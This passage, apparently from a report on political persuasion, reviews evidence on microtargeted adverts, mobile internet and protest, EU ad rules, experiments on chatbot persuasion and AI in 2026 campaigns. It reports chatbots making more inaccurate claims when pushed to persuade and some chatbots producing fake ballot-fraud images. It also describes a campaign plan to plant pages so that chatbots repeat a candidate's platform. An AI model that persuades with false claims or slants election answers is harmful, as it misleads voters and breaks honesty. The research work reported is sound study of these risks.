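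Choosing adverts by one characteristic of the viewer, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advert. Using two, three or four characteristics was no more persuasive than using one.

This is probably because each extra characteristic splits the audience into smaller groups. Four characteristics with two values each produce 16 kinds of voter, and a campaign needs enough data on each kind to learn which advert suits it. The gains are also small if people mostly respond to an advert in the same way, as they did in the 59 experiments on adverts from the 2016 campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company selling goods on Facebook learns who bought them and can keep adjusting its adverts, but a campaign rarely finds out how anybody voted.

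The 70% gain is relative to a small baseline, and it was measured in people the researchers paid to watch. The benefit also varied a lot between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Harukawa goes further, concluding from his own experiment that microtargeting might change the result of a close election with many uncommitted voters. This could be true, but an opponent can buy the same kind of targeting from the same platforms.

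Campaigns can also improve their adverts without targeting, by testing several and running the best. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people.

### Larger effects in Mexico, and cheaper entry for lesser-known candidates

The Mexican result in the table comes from *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, by Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues. Borde Político, a Mexican open-government group, paid for 26-second Facebook videos in the week before the 2018 municipal elections. The videos showed how much irregular spending the federal auditor had found in the viewer's municipality, but did not ask viewers to vote for a particular party.

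The researchers randomly chose whether the adverts would target none, 20% or 80% of the voters in each of 128 municipalities, and which neighbourhoods would get them. In the targeted neighbourhoods, parties whose mayors had a clean or nearly clean record gained 6 to 7 percentage points. Mayors with worse records did not lose a statistically significant share of the vote, perhaps because people already knew about those records.

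The adverts had a larger effect when more of a voter's neighbours were also targeted. The gain for clean mayors was 7 to 8 points where the adverts targeted 80% of the electorate, and 2 to 3 points where they targeted 20%. In the municipalities with the wider campaign, votes shifted almost as much in nearby neighbourhoods that got no adverts as in those that did. The effects were also larger where more residents were friends with each other on Facebook.

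If these figures are right, people must have passed the message on, because only about 15% of the targeted adults watched three seconds or more of a video. If nobody else had changed their vote, roughly four in ten of those viewers would have had to switch to produce a gain of 6 to 7 points. Conversation also helped spread Reformation pamphlets and carry RTLM's influence between Rwandan villages.

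The experiment also had conditions that American presidential campaigns lack. The information was new and came from an official auditor, and no rival advert contradicted it in the final week. Voters know much less about a mayor's accounts than about a president. The gains went to parties already in office, so the adverts seem to have protected honest incumbents more than they helped challengers.

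In the United States, the clearest benefit to outsiders is that they can advertise at all. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) compared the Facebook and television adverts of all candidates for federal, statewide and state legislative office in 2018. A much wider range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, especially in races for lower offices. Candidates who used both started earlier on Facebook, and their Facebook adverts were more partisan and less negative.

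Travis Ridout, one of the researchers, told Washington State University that social media can help challengers and other candidates who have little money or are not well known. Such candidates also gain the most from each television advert. But Fowler and colleagues studied which candidates advertised and did not examine who won. Incumbents can buy Facebook adverts too, so making it cheaper for everyone to start advertising might leave the same people in office.

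### Unpaid posts and mobile internet

An unpaid post costs even less than a Facebook advert. It needs only a phone and a connection, not a licence or a broadcaster willing to sell time. It may reach nobody, because people choose whom to follow and the platform's software decides which posts to show them. But an outsider whose message people want to share can reach millions, and followers who come back each day renew the effect, as regular viewers of a television channel do.

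In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya studied the arrival of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for social media and video. They used coverage maps and Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare how opinion changed in regions that got 3G earlier and later.

On average, people became less satisfied with their government as 3G spread, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The effect was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet. When corruption scandals broke, such as the 2016 leak of the Panama Papers on offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt. So part of the effect probably came from accurate news that other media had kept from them.

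In Europe, governing parties lost votes where 3G expanded. Anti-establishment populist parties gained votes there, but other opposition parties did not. This fits the idea that the new channel was most useful to politicians who had been getting little or unfavourable coverage elsewhere. If mobile internet had only made voters unhappy with whoever was in power, the other opposition parties should have gained too.

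The comparison is imperfect because phone companies chose where to build first, and regions that got 3G early may have been changing in other ways. Mobile internet also brought people far more than political posts, including online newspapers, so the study does not isolate the effect of social media. The study is still some of the best evidence that a fall in entry cost changed how people voted across many countries.

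*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies one social network, the Russian site VK. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, soon after he had been a student in St Petersburg, and its first users were mostly students at his university. They told friends and relatives at home, so VK spread early in the cities they came from. The paper compares these cities with others that had sent students to the same university a few years earlier or later. Which cities had students there when VK began was largely a matter of chance, which makes it a good instrument for how widely people used VK.

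In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. "Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" estimates that 10% more users of VK, a Russian social network, in a city raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

The researchers conclude that VK made protests easier to organise, because people could see when and where to meet and how many others were going. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as we would expect if activists needed everyone on the same network. VK does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government, since support for the government was higher in cities where more people used it.

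The protests did not remove anyone from power. Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in March 2012, and the government raised the penalties for unauthorised demonstrations that June. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security services data about organisers of protests in Ukraine. A company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a businessman on good terms with the Kremlin, then took full ownership. The state had gained control of NTV in much the same way.

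Mobile internet and VK both helped outsiders, but a government could limit the benefit. Censorship removed the effect of 3G on confidence in government, and a change of owner made VK far less safe for the opposition. In Europe, where governments did neither, outsiders gained seats in parliament.

### The end of political adverts on Facebook and Google in the EU

Platforms can also choose to stop running political adverts. Twitter did so in 2019, and Meta temporarily stopped showing them in the United States, starting on the day of the 2020 election. In the European Union, a new law led the largest sellers of political adverts to stop selling them there.

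The EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Every political advert must now carry a label that shows who paid for it, and platforms must keep a public record of its cost and targeting. Advertisers may use people's personal data to target political adverts online only if those people specifically consent, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of their annual turnover.

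Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both said the law was too uncertain or too complicated to work with. Meta's decision also covered adverts on social issues, so charities and campaign groups, as well as parties, can no longer buy such adverts there, though politicians can still post for free.

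Going by the American trials, the withdrawal should make little difference to large, well-known parties. It could do more harm to new parties and local candidates, who cannot easily afford other advertising, unless they attract attention with unpaid posts. Relying on unpaid posts would favour candidates who already have many followers or are good at provoking people to share what they write.

The effect will be difficult to measure because Google and Meta withdrew the adverts from all 27 member states within a few weeks of each other, leaving no part of the EU as a comparison. Researchers could instead test whether parties that had depended most on Facebook and Google adverts lost ground to similar parties that had not.

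## Experiments on AI persuasion

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer people who disagree with it, and it can hold thousands of such conversations at once. Since late 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much difference this makes.

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. People recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site, rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat by text with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something nonpolitical or has no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher on the 100-point scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

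### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

Conversations with AI models changed opinions more than written messages did. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word argument moved opinion by 6.1 points when written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 6.9 points when written by the larger GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models moved it about 3 to 3.5 points more.

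Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Later training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In the method that worked, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can often run on a laptop, so a group can build a persuasive chatbot without access to the most advanced systems.

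Personal data helped very little. Giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on data that included age, gender and party, added 0.4 points to an effect of about 8.5. Similarly, in the experiments on microtargeted adverts, using several characteristics worked no better than using one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the British result, but the British experiment had 77,000 participants and could detect a difference that a smaller one would miss.

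### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points. Some techniques that political scientists had thought promising did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences.

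In the experiment, models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims accurate. The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot combining every persuasive advantage found in the study would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

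Making false claims does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the paper, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

Asking for facts may not make every model more persuasive, though. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues gave four newer models the same fact-based instructions in an American experiment with 12,988 people. Support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants rose by 19.6 percentage points with those instructions and by 21.0 with plain ones. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. The instructions made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, cutting its average effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.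 The results may differ from the British study's because some newer models already use plenty of facts when asked only to persuade.

### Conversations about candidates

Opinions on a policy are usually easier to change than a choice of president. Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change either in a December 2025 *Nature* study. Two months before the 2024 election, they recruited 2,306 Americans, asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned each person a chatbot that supported one of them. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), each conversation had three rounds of messages, and the model had to stay respectful and factual while adapting its case to the person's stated preferences.

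The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron reports that the Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Effects also reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

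The American results are consistent with those for television adverts, which have the least effect in presidential races because most voters already have firm views of the candidates. It is less clear why Canadians and Poles changed their views so much more. The conversations did little to strengthen the views of people who already supported the chatbot's candidate (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

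Here too, chatbots were far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts, and talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to be factual.

Rand said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Participants stated these intentions after a conversation with one side's chatbot. The experiment did not test what happens when voters then hear from the other side, as they might the next day in a real campaign.

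### AI against debaters and canvassers

Those studies did not show whether a skilled person could have done as well as the chatbot. Some of the same researchers tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

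The human persuaders had strong financial reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
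| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four rows come from a combined analysis of the three experiments, in which AI's effect was about 12.9 points. AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the experiment that tested them, where AI's effect was slightly larger, so the figures in that row do not add up to 12.9. Measured the same way, AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching seems to have narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

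The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the best of them, a coached debater, was 4 points below AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. The 48% is an upper limit on the share of opponents AI persuaded, since some people give a different answer after any conversation.

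AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When AI was slowed down to match the debaters, its messages averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the slowed-down AI and coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

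The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

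These results are good evidence that the volume of claims explains AI's lead, but they are not conclusive. The speed limit changed the length and pace of the messages as well as the number of claims, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately. They suggest several reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

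The rules of the experiment may also have widened AI's lead. Persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker could do both, though they might well have used AI to write the prepared text. The conversations were also all in text between strangers, and the debaters and canvassers might have done better in person or with people who already trusted them.

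### Signing and giving

Changing people's minds is of limited use to a campaign if they don't act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the group behind the petition.

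In the first experiment, run in September 2025, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In the second, run in March 2026, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign. People in the first experiment also received a bonus, and those in the AI group donated 8 pence more of it to the organisation than the control group did.

The AI's effect on people's opinions was largely unrelated to its effect on their actions. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, those that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting signatures. The same was true of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan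 when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

The lack of a link between opinion change and signing is weaker evidence than it may seem that the two effects are separate. All eight strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, which leaves little variation to correlate with opinion change, and a comparison of eight or 15 conditions could easily miss a moderate correlation. Better evidence is that the effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. Parties face the same division between winning converts and turning out their own supporters.

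The experiment with debaters and canvassers included a similar test. Eighteen professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, so facts about an action can persuade people to take it.

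Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations came out of money that the researchers had just given people. Voting takes more effort, and neither study tested whether a conversation with AI would get people to vote.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappears within months, though it seems to fade more slowly than the effect of an advert.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
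|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| American presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| American immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| AI against debaters and canvassers | 5 to 10 months, median 10 | 14% |

The last row comes from a survey in September 2026, in which 2,782 of the original participants rated the same statements again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

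The table suggests that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it kept falling to 40% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. A small part therefore seems to last, although the rows describe different studies and the later survey covered only people who chose to return. The researchers had not planned that survey in advance, but they argue that people who were only trying to please them probably wouldn't have kept pretending for months.

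The 1.9-point effect was measured after a single conversation, but many people talk to chatbots every day. Repetition might renew the effect, as it seems to for Fox News viewers, or people might stop listening. This would be hard to test experimentally. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video clip from partisan media could influence people for up to a week, but concluded that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

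### Paid volunteers

Almost everyone in these experiments had signed up to answer surveys for money. They had set aside time and usually expected to discuss politics. In the study of candidates, they also knew that the AI would try to change their minds. A median of 14 minutes of attentive reading is a lot to expect from a voter who was looking at something else.

People on survey sites may also be easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues compared chatbot transcripts from Prolific participants and from people who had clicked on an advert on Meta. They found signs that the Prolific group were more persuadable or more willing to engage than ordinary Americans, which they warn could make chatbots look more effective than they are.

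### Cheap conversation, expensive attention

AI makes it cheap to write messages, tailor them and hold conversations. Conversation is the most important of these, and tailoring so far adds little persuasion. Fourteen minutes of a human persuader's time costs £2.80 even at the £12 an hour that ordinary Prolific workers earned, and about £33 at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour. The computing for each of Chen and colleagues' chatbot conversations cost about five cents.

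This saving barely lowers the cost per persuaded person, because AI does not make it cheaper to find people willing to talk. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $74 to win one lasting supporter through Meta adverts that offered no payment. Only about $1 of that was for computing, and the rest was for recruiting people.

| Method | Cost per persuaded person | Main assumption or source |
|---|---|---|
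| Chatbot, Meta invitation without payment | $74 | The whole survey effect survives in real life |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $53 | Same |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $48 | Same |
| YouTube advert | $100 | 1% of the survey effect survives |
| YouTube advert | About $7 | 14% survives, the median expert's guess |
| Facebook and Instagram adverts, 2020 | About $70 | Field experiment, not statistically significant |
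| Television adverts for president | $170 to $365 | Votes in neighbouring counties |
| Television adverts for governor | $125 | Votes in neighbouring counties |

The chatbot figures measure support for a policy, and those in the last three rows measure votes, which are usually harder to win. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their survey effect in real life, the $74 would become more than $500. However, the better models that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 raised support for in-state tuition by about 20 points, compared with about 13 for the earlier model. If the same share of the larger gain lasted, the $74 would fall to about $47.

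Reaching many people is also hard. Chen and colleagues calculate that talking to all of the roughly 110,000 active American users of Prolific would win about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid invitation to 130 million American adults on Meta would win at most about 57,000. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters if the effect were 1% of that in the survey, or nearly 300,000 if it were 14%.

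Ben Tappin makes the general point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). The total influence of a message depends on how many people see it as well as on how much it persuades each of them, and research has concentrated on the second. The effect on a whole electorate is

average effect = share of voters reached × effect on each person reached

If 2% of voters had a conversation like those in the experiment with debaters, the immediate effect of 12.9 points would average 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points, across all voters. The effect after a median of ten months, 1.9 points, would average about 0.04. The 2% assumption is generous, since fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid invitation on Meta wrote two or more messages.

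Both results are in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement with a policy, not shares of the vote. Someone whose rating rises from 20 to 33 has changed their view a lot but probably still votes the same way. To raise average agreement by one point, a campaign would need to hold these conversations with nearly 8% of voters just before the vote, or with more than half of them ten months earlier. A rival with its own chatbot could cancel some of the gain.

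The calculation would change if the persuader already had people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to ask about politics, and the companies that run them do not have to pay people to start a conversation. But people who open a chatbot for help with something else might ignore a political argument, or never bring up a subject that could lead to one.

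## AI persuasion in elections so far

Outside experiments, nobody pays voters to read a chatbot's arguments. AI first reached voters mainly through fake images and recordings. Since 2025 it has also reached them through campaign chatbots that exchange texts with them, and through the chatbots they already use for other things. Plenty of evidence shows that campaigns and voters use these tools, but hardly any shows whether the tools change votes.

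### The forecasts for 2024

Nearly half of the world's people could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release. One writer warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, described deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) of politicians as "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

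Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the large effects had not appeared. Much of that evidence consists of counts of how much viral or false content involved AI:

| What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during the 2024 elections | Under 1% |
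| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Content that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked in the United States | About 6% |

Some fakes did reach many people. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian rival won. Nobody knows whether the recording affected the result, because many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia.

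*Don't Panic (Yet)* gives several reasons why AI made so little difference. A fake has no effect unless people see it, and AI does not give the people who make fakes a larger share of the public's attention. False material was already easy to produce, since anyone can put a misleading caption on a real photograph. People mostly accept false stories that suit their existing views. They also judge a video by who shares it, and AI cannot make an unknown account as trusted as the BBC. Campaigns were also slow to use AI. Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, found that most American campaign teams used it for tasks such as drafting emails and planning events.

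But if campaigns hardly used AI to persuade people in 2024, the results are weak evidence about what would happen if they used it more. The counts also cover only viral or false content, so they would leave out a chatbot that persuaded people with mostly accurate claims.

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would have left traces, such as unexpected gaps between polls and results. This is a good argument against very large effects but not against moderate ones. Economists could detect Fox News's small effect on voting in 2000 only by comparing thousands of towns. Simon and Altay accept that subtler effects are possible and that researchers need much better data.

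Some of the review's evidence is also out of date. It found that chatbots were no more persuasive than the best existing messages, but AI has since beaten champion debaters in experiments. The review's point about scarce attention has held up better. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability.

### Campaign texts that answer back

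Campaigns have long sent text messages in bulk, but they rarely had enough staff to answer the replies. Several companies now sell AI that answers them. A person usually writes and sends the first text, often a short introduction and a question, and the AI takes over if the voter responds. Deseret News (2026) reports that one company, Convos, trains its AI on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points.

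The clearest example comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of 7 April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned outside group, hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Convos's AI assistant texted 1.1 million people, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that this led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

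Taylor won easily, but the texts probably had little to do with it. About 0.9% of the people who received a text had a conversation, almost the same as the share who replied more than once to the paid invitation that Chen and colleagues tested on Meta. If all 10,000 people who had a conversation voted and one in ten switched to Taylor, the rate in the experiments in Canada and Poland, she would have gained 1,000 votes. About 1.5 million people voted (Pirlot, 2026, *Voter turnout in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*), so that is less than 0.1 points of vote share. A week before the vote, ABC News (2026) noted that Taylor had raised far more money than her opponent.

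The companies' other figures also measure activity. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, who said in July that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients exchange that many. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026, half its target for the year.

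No published trial seems to have tested whether these conversations win votes. The number of conversations does not show whether they do, because people who reply may already support the candidate or may enjoy arguing with a machine. The messages may also put off some recipients. A woman in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed" and that she could not tell who was behind them.

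It is hard to say who uses AI texting most, because vendors say their clients prefer to keep quiet about it. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, thinks this is because Democrats worry more about AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Still, some of the known users are Democrats. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, who was challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted more people to feel that the campaign was listening to them.

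### Asking a chatbot about the election

Voters who choose to ask a chatbot about an election are already paying attention to it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, about half used chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

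*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, among that 8%, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere. Another 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Adults under 50 were nearly three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information.

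Other estimates are higher. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, said in October that 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, though his figure may include earlier elections. Many more people see AI answers at the top of ordinary search results, and may not think of that as using a chatbot.

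The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six chatbots with 2,400 election questions and prompts. In *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, Greenwood (2026) reports that 29% of the answers to ordinary questions in English had some flaw, as did 55% of those in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers in English 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

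Kevin Greene of Princeton University found fewer problems. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that chatbots in his study mostly gave accurate answers about when, where and how to vote, with accuracy of 92–95%. The two results are closer than they look, because more than half of the flawed English answers in the Institute's test were incomplete or unclear. About 12% were outdated or wrong.

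A wrong date or polling place could keep someone from voting. Both studies found worse answers in Spanish, so the harm may fall more heavily on voters who use Spanish, whereas errors spread evenly across voters would not favour either side.

Chatbots' advice about candidates could matter more. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots recommended candidates to people who asked. A campaign's chatbot competes with its opponent's, but a popular general chatbot that leaned slightly towards one party would do so in millions of conversations. Simon and Altay acknowledge that a company could do this deliberately, but expect that people would notice and object to all but the subtlest attempts. A small, unintended lean might be harder to spot.

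They also doubt that people who become attached to a chatbot will adopt its politics, because people seldom change their views to match a romantic partner's. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because most people choose partners who already agree with them and so have few views to change.

### Writing for chatbots

Chatbots often search the web before answering, so a candidate can try to influence their answers by changing what the chatbots find. Consultants call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank well on Google.

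*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, describes a proposal Reuters obtained that a Texas firm, Visigent, had written for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenging the governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed to track how the main chatbots answered political questions and to create hundreds of policy pages and citations designed for them to pick up. It would also pay for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, post on Reddit and YouTube, and then keep altering the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted the plan. Visigent said it had six political campaigns as clients but did not name them.

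This method appeals to campaigns partly because they can track its results by asking a chatbot the same question every day. A better answer may still win few votes, since few people may ask the question and fewer may act on the reply.

Fees ranged from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for a full service with paid placements, but some of the most useful steps are free. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of Denver's public transport district, an office that chatbots seemed to have no information about. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits new candidates, had found the problem with a tool it built to track chatbots' answers about the people it supports. The candidate posted his profile on Ballotpedia, an election information site, and got profiles for his opponents too, so that the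 site would list the race.

Little-known candidates may benefit mainly from being visible to chatbots at all. Meg Schwenzfeier of Caucus AI told Reuters that most candidates in 2026 concentrated on getting their websites to appear in chatbots' answers. Incumbents can do the same, and they usually start with more news coverage for chatbots to find.

### Rules and safeguards

The United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in 2026. These rules may help voters decide whom to trust, but they probably don't remove much of the persuasive effect, since participants in the experiments on presidential candidates knew what the AI was trying to do.

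Some texting companies have set their own limits. Peerly's chief executive, Josh Justice, told NPR he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. A co-head of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, said users could lead a chatbot to say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice.

AI companies' safeguards worked better on text than on images. Some chatbots refused to answer election questions at all. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 91% of the English answers rejected the false or loaded premise of a leading question, and about 1% supported it. But when researchers asked for fake evidence of fraud before the midterms, several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

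### After the November 2026 vote

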